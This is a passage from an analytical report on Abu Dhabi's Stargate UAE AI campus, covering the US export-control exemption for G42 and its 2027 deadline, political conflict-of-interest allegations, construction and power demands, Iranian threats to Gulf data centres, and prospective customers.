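The government category is narrower than it appears, because Abu Dhabi does much of its business through state-owned companies and funds. The American category covers OpenAI and Oracle, which operate Stargate UAE. BIS also made this category eligible for STA, citing in part the need for security equipment such as thermal cameras at data centres.

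The American companies' approval automatically covers their subsidiaries. BIS did not include the same provision for G42, and the list does not name Khazna, the G42 company building the campus. Khazna would apparently need its own approval to take delivery of chips or use them itself.

The exemption also requires that each shipment's ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) and all its end users be on the list. Intermediaries and purchasers do not have to be. If G42 took delivery of servers and passed them to an unlisted Emirati bank to run, the exemption would not apply. It is less clear whether it would apply if the bank rented time on G42's servers over the internet. BIS did not say in the rule whether such a customer counts as an end user, although remote access was one of the main worries about the campus.

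The restrictions on prohibited uses and users in Part 744 of the regulations still apply to listed buyers. For example, an exporter who knows that chips are destined for a prohibited weapons programme needs a licence even if G42 is the buyer.

Other companies can ask to join by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and make a decision, and BIS notifies the applicant within another five days. The procedure states no role for the defence or energy departments. BIS will consider national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance, but it has not specified what an application should contain, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*.

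BIS expects the new exceptions to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. A single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so this figure is a poor measure of how much technology will move.

### The April 2027 deadline

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. BIS wrote that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep it through the same procedure as a new applicant. BIS did not define a US company. The eight American firms on the list are "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests a test based on location, but the reported negotiations have been about ownership.

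The binding text is stricter than the explanation that precedes it. Under it, the approval expires automatically unless BIS gives notice, so even a converted G42 would seem to need BIS to act. A sale of control to one of the eight listed companies might be an exception, since their approval already covers subsidiaries.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. The Journal cited several people familiar with the discussions. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gave a more modest account of the same report in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), saying that G42 was considering selling some of its shares.

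On 4 September, Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed people, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 would not comment on confidential discussions, according to TNW. No buyer seems to have been announced by early December, four months before the deadline.

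American investment alone has not been enough, since Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42. An American majority owner could give Washington back some of the oversight it lost when it stopped requiring licences. But G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and Abu Dhabi seems unlikely to give up real control of its main AI company.

### Why BIS gave the UAE special treatment

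*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presented the change as recognition of an ally. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its support for American interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the strikes on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. In the rule, BIS added that the UAE was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, had over $1 trillion invested in the United States, and led its region in running a system of export controls.

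Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the war began, the Wall Street Journal reported, they went directly to the White House and pointed to India, which gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because India belongs to at least one of the multilateral export control regimes, groups of countries that coordinate their controls on weapons-related technology. Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of them. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in A:5.

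Career staff at the Commerce Department had warned against the move, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which relied on three former officials and two other people. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran, but that this did not prove it could keep a data centre secure. BIS said that the Emirati system of controls worked and that BIS cooperates with local authorities against diversion. It published no assessment of the risk to AI chips specifically, so outsiders cannot verify whether it addressed the staff's concerns.

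### MGX and World Liberty Financial

In the rule, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the Abu Dhabi fund MGX for chips and servers bound for the UAE. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that MGX is not an approved entity, so it still has to apply. BIS made no similar statement about any other company.

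In May 2025 World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, USD1, for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, which for USD1 is one dollar. The issuer keeps customers' dollars in reserve and can earn interest on them. At 4 per cent, reserves of $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee.

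The $500 million Emirati investment in World Liberty, made just before the inauguration, is more directly connected to G42. The Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon had signed the deal, which gave a company linked to him, Aryam Investment 1, a 49 per cent stake. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and at least $31 million went to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy and a co-founder of World Liberty. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board.

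Democrats in Congress asked about these ties before the 2026 rule. In September 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Elissa Slotkin called for an investigation into Sacks's and Witkoff's roles in the chip deals. The State Department's watchdog replied in December but did not commit to one, according to Middle East Eye.

When BIS announced the rule, Warren called it a "corrupt deal" and demanded that Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testify. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she put Trump's own gain from the World Liberty deal at $263 million. In August she wrote to Lutnick to request any security risk analysis his department had done before the change and to ask whether other departments had objected (Senate Banking Committee (2026)).

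The White House denies any conflict of interest. It responded to reports of Tahnoon's stake by saying that "President Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November 2026 Trump confirmed that he co-owned World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its Emirati-linked investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). The trust is a weak defence, because Trump's sons are also behind World Liberty, and Eric Trump signed the $500 million deal.

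Helberg, the State Department official, gave a better answer to the accusation at a House hearing in February 2026. He said it assumed that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, but that the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. The 2025 approvals fit his account fairly well. They came slowly, the first ones left out G42, and Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same allowance as G42 on the same day.

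His argument explains less easily why BIS gave the UAE terms in July 2026 that no other country in the region had. The war, the family's business, or both could explain it. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it. That is accurate but not very reassuring, since officials would be unlikely to record such a motive in a published regulation.

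## What has been built, and how did the Iran war change the plan?

The partners promised the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE for 2026, but no news report up to 7 December seems to confirm that this capacity is running. Work on this stage continued through the Iran war. The war seems to have affected the rest of the campus more, and Emirati officials may now spread that part across several sites.

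### Construction, cost and schedule

The US Department of Commerce announced the groundbreaking for the 1-gigawatt data centre in May 2025, and Reuters also dates the start of construction to that year. In October, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* said the project was making little progress because US officials had not settled the security conditions for the chips as of June. Both accounts can be true, because a data centre can be built before anyone has permission to install the chips.

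Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had 25 data centres in the UAE with a combined capacity of 230 megawatts, according to Petroleum Economist's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix*. The first stage of Stargate UAE would nearly double that total.

Reuters puts the cost of the full 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion, in a report carried as The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It does not give a source for the figure or specify whether it includes the chips. A newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), gives a figure of "up to $10 billion" and attributes it to the partners. The lower figure matches the top of the range Axios's source gave in 2025 for Emirati investment in the Gulf, so it may cover only the Emirati share, though neither account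 explains the difference. At Reuters' price per gigawatt, the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cost $150 billion.

In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the campus's first phase should be operational before the end of the year. That presumably means the first 200 megawatts, although the Commerce Department had used "Phase 1" to mean the whole gigawatt.

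Khazna narrowed the date in September, telling Bloomberg that it still planned to start up the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter. The Bloomberg story, which Al-Eqtisadiah published in Arabic as *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), also cited people familiar with the project, who said work had continued after measures to protect staff at the height of the war. In mid-November IT Business Net still wrote that the capacity was "supposed to be live this year". On 7 December Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* (2026) reported a speech in which G42's Peng Xiao said the UAE was still building its data-centre campuses.

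The partners have publicised each step of this project heavily, so an opening would probably have made the news. But the site isn't necessarily idle. Operators can test servers for weeks before they announce anything, and the UAE confirmed a first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips in May.

The name may be changing too. The Bloomberg story said the campus had reportedly stopped using "Stargate" for its first phase. OpenAI had already scaled back plans for other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the brand from newer projects. Dropping the name isn't good evidence that OpenAI is leaving Abu Dhabi, where it signed several new agreements two months later.

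### Where the electricity would come from

The plan is to power the campus with a mix of nuclear, solar and gas. The servers also have to run at night, so much of the supply must come from the nuclear and gas plants or from batteries. EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity, is responsible for securing that supply. MEED's *Unlocking AI's carbon conundrum* describes EWEC's task as providing the project with clean, cheap power around the clock. Neither EWEC nor G42 appears to have published a power contract for the site, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 5 gigawatts EWEC has secured.

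At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of current Emirati demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Running at 5 gigawatts all year, it would use 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is 25 per cent of the 173 TWh that Wood Mackenzie estimates the country used in 2025, as cited in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

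The share is higher if the 5 gigawatts excludes cooling and other overheads. IT Business Net adds 18 per cent for these, which it says is the design standard for modern data centres in the UAE, and estimates the share at about 30 per cent of national demand.

| Capacity | TWh a year, overheads included in capacity | Share of 2025 demand | TWh a year, 18 per cent added | Share of 2025 demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
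| 200 MW | 1.8 | 1% | 2.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 GW | 8.8 | 5% | 10.3 | 6% |
| 5 GW | 43.8 | 25% | 51.7 | 30% |

These figures are all upper limits, because no data centre runs at full load all year. At 70 per cent of full load, the campus would use electricity equal to about 18 per cent of 2025 demand, excluding any extra overheads.

The Barakah nuclear plant has a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts and meets 25 per cent of the UAE's electricity needs, according to ORF Middle East's *The UAE’s pivot from oil power to AI hub*. Homes and businesses already use that electricity, so the full campus would need roughly the output of a second Barakah.

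Forecasters don't seem to expect this soon. Wood Mackenzie estimated in March 2026 that the UAE's data centres would use just over 6 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025. The increase equals a constant load of around 340 megawatts, enough for the first stage of Stargate UAE but not for the full gigawatt. Either the forecast leaves out most of the campus or Wood Mackenzie doubts that it will be running by then. Chambers warns that data centres could take a far larger share of electricity demand and that the UAE may need more gas turbines.

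The problem includes the grid as well as power stations. In the month of the campus announcement, the energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, said there were "not enough plans or investments to replace the older grid", Argus Media reported.

### The war reaches the data centres

Iran responded to the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026 by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times.

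In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the complex, whose location had not been public, is near Al Dhafra Air Base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and Iran has targeted it during the war, so missiles aimed at the base could also put the campus at risk.

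The danger continued after the spring. In July, Iran said it had fired missiles at two Amazon data centres in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage at both. Iran and the United States exchanged strikes again around the start of September, as Khazna repeated its fourth-quarter target. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported any damage to the Abu Dhabi campus.

### The redesign Reuters reported

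On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. Its six anonymous sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the discussions. They said Emirati officials began the review soon after the Iranian attacks started. The sources did not all describe the same changes, and some of the more striking details come from only one or two of them.

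| Reported change | Sources |
|---|---|
| Officials are revising the plan because of the war | Six |
| A network of sites across the UAE will probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus | Four |
| The design will include air defences, with drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming | Three |
| The first phase will continue as planned, with some added protection from aerial attack | Two |
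| Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains | Two |
| Builders will probably use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | One |

Officials were also considering building some facilities underground. The UAE is mostly flat desert, with mountains in the north and north-east, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Building there would put part of the project well outside Abu Dhabi.

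G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" to meet standards of security and resilience. This doesn't really contradict the report, since the first phase could be on schedule while officials change the plans for all later phases, and G42 did not deny that officials were considering other sites. OpenAI said it was making "good progress" on its infrastructure and adoption priorities in the UAE, which doesn't settle whether the later plans are changing either. SoftBank declined to comment, and Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati advanced technology ministry did not respond.

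Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how much the changes might affect construction costs and the timetable. Costs seem likely to rise, because several smaller sites would each need a grid connection, cooling and guards, and tunnelling into a mountain is unlikely to be cheaper than building on open desert.

A network of sites would be harder for Iran to knock out in one attack. It would work well for serving finished models to customers, but training the largest AI models is easier when all the chips are in one place, and American inspectors would have more buildings to visit. Export permission should be less of an obstacle, because the July 2026 rule approves recipients in the UAE and does not tie them to a particular site.

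Daniel Benaim, who oversaw Arabian Peninsula affairs at the State Department under President Biden, told Reuters that hardening such infrastructure was "vitally necessary". He called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had long promoted themselves as safe havens. The attacks on Amazon had already shown that ordinary commercial data centres were vulnerable, so some redesign would be prudent even if Iran never carried out its threat against Stargate UAE.

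### Who would use the computing power

The clearest local customer is ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 on 2 November 2026. Under the agreement, ADNOC expects to be the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier, a product for AI agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in the country and met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi that day (Gnana, 2026, *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*).

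G42 is taking part in the deal through its subsidiary Inception 42, which will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data and operations in stages. Inception 42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, told CNN Business Arabic that the agreement is part of a wider five-year partnership with OpenAI. The partnership also covers government, business and education, and the two companies intend to add other sectors gradually.

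The ADNOC agreement will use computing infrastructure in the UAE, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI PARTNERSHIP* (2026). That could equally mean Stargate UAE or existing data centres.

ADNOC's interest is also weak evidence of demand from independent buyers, because the Abu Dhabi government owns the company and is promoting the campus. Abu Dhabi has financial ties to OpenAI as well. OpenAI's autumn agreements there included sovereign investment institutions, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

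The government may become a large user. In April 2026 it set a target of applying AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Xiao said in December that G42 had estimated how much computing each sector would need to raise its productivity and had concluded that the country must build more. Al Bayan's account of the speech gives no figures for those needs, so it is hard to compare them with 200 megawatts or 5 gigawatts.

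G42 also hopes to sell AI services abroad. In October, Xiao told a Dubai conference that the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). He said it could potentially reach about four billion people. As EconoTimes pointed out, this is not a count of customers, and G42's announcement of the project contains no export revenue forecast or names of overseas buyers.

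In December, Xiao supported the idea by estimating that Emirati data centres could reach nearly half of Africa in under 100 milliseconds, more than half of Europe in under 60 and Singapore in under 50. The Singapore figure is only possible one way. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip of nearly 12,000 kilometres takes at least 59 milliseconds. That delay would hardly bother someone waiting for a chatbot's answer. With connections this fast, the UAE could serve these markets, but customers there may still choose a closer supplier.

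There is some firmer evidence of demand from American companies. According to Chambers, Khazna is delivering a separate 200-megawatt expansion for Microsoft, part of Microsoft's $15.2 billion commitment to the UAE. Khazna told Bloomberg that it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence because of the war, although it has a commercial interest in saying so. An adviser to data-centre operators in the region told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred but some international ones preferred to wait.

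Xiao expects a global shortage of computing power even if companies stop training new models. In *The gigawatt bubble*, the consultancy Strategy& suggests that developers could instead build far too much. It expects total data-centre capacity in the Gulf states to grow from 1 gigawatt to 4 gigawatts or more over five years. Unless growth reaches the upper end of that forecast, the total will be less than the planned size of this campus alone. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds could pay for the buildings and electricity. But he warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies and clear compliance with US rules, the projects could end up as high-tech real estate with no servers inside.
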